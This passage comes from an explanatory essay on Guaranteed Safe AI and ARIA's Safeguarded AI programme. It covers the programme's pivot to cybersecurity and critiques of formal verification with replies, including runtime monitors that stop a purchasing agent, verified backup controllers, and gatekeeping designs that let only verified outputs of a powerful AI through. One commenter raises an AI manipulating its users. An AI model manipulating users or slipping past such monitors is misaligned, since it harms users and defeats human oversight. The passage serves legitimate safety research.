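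The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then its director, explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to fund specialised ones. According to Ammann, who has since become director, the programme moved the £18 million set aside for specialised models to tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and models. Ammann also thinks countries are now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme cancelled a planned second phase of work on physical applications and now concentrates on cybersecurity.

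Ammann cites an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, but AI could reduce that effort.

### Criticisms and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* collects objections to the approach and answers them. Many come from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that a proof about a model establishes little about the physical world. For example, engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed.

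The essay replies that a cautious model can be right without being exact, like the earlier car model that allowed for a range of braking strengths. It also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The simulation represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But the essay concedes that the simulation had no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, not that they can support guarantees.

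One commenter on the essay calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and informative. The commenter approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but sees no need for it if the guarantee is real. The essay's account of monitoring answers the second objection. A guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. If a seller charges the purchasing agent more than the declared maximum, the proof no longer applies, but a monitor can detect the charge and stop the agent.

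Dickson also objects that advocates promise zero failure rates for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm, so one can guarantee, for instance, a risk of at most 1 per cent. This answers the objection as worded, though someone still has to justify the probabilities in the model.

Dickson also objects that guarantees will cover only short periods. The essay accepts that this is an open question, but argues that short guarantees can be enough if a system has a reliable way to stop. In one design, an advanced controller runs only as long as a simpler, verified backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead, repeating the check as the system runs. The purchasing agent's shield works this way if stopping is free. The argument is weaker for systems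 whose harm appears only later, since no backup can recover a secret that the agent has already published.

Critics also doubt that anyone can write good enough specifications, and the evidence so far supports them. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models preserved the meaning of requirements in only 25 to 34 per cent of cases when translating them into a formal planning language. Ammann agrees that trust in a verified system depends on its specification and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

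The hardest objection to answer appears in another comment on the essay. The commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI won't manipulate its users, and what share of valuable work would be covered if such systems were used only for tasks with a formal specification. The essay's design keeps a powerful AI from acting on the world directly and lets only verified outputs through. This works for a power grid schedule or a piece of code with a proof, but it offers little for tasks such as giving advice, where the output is meant to influence someone. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity fits this division, because software, unlike its users, can often be described completely.
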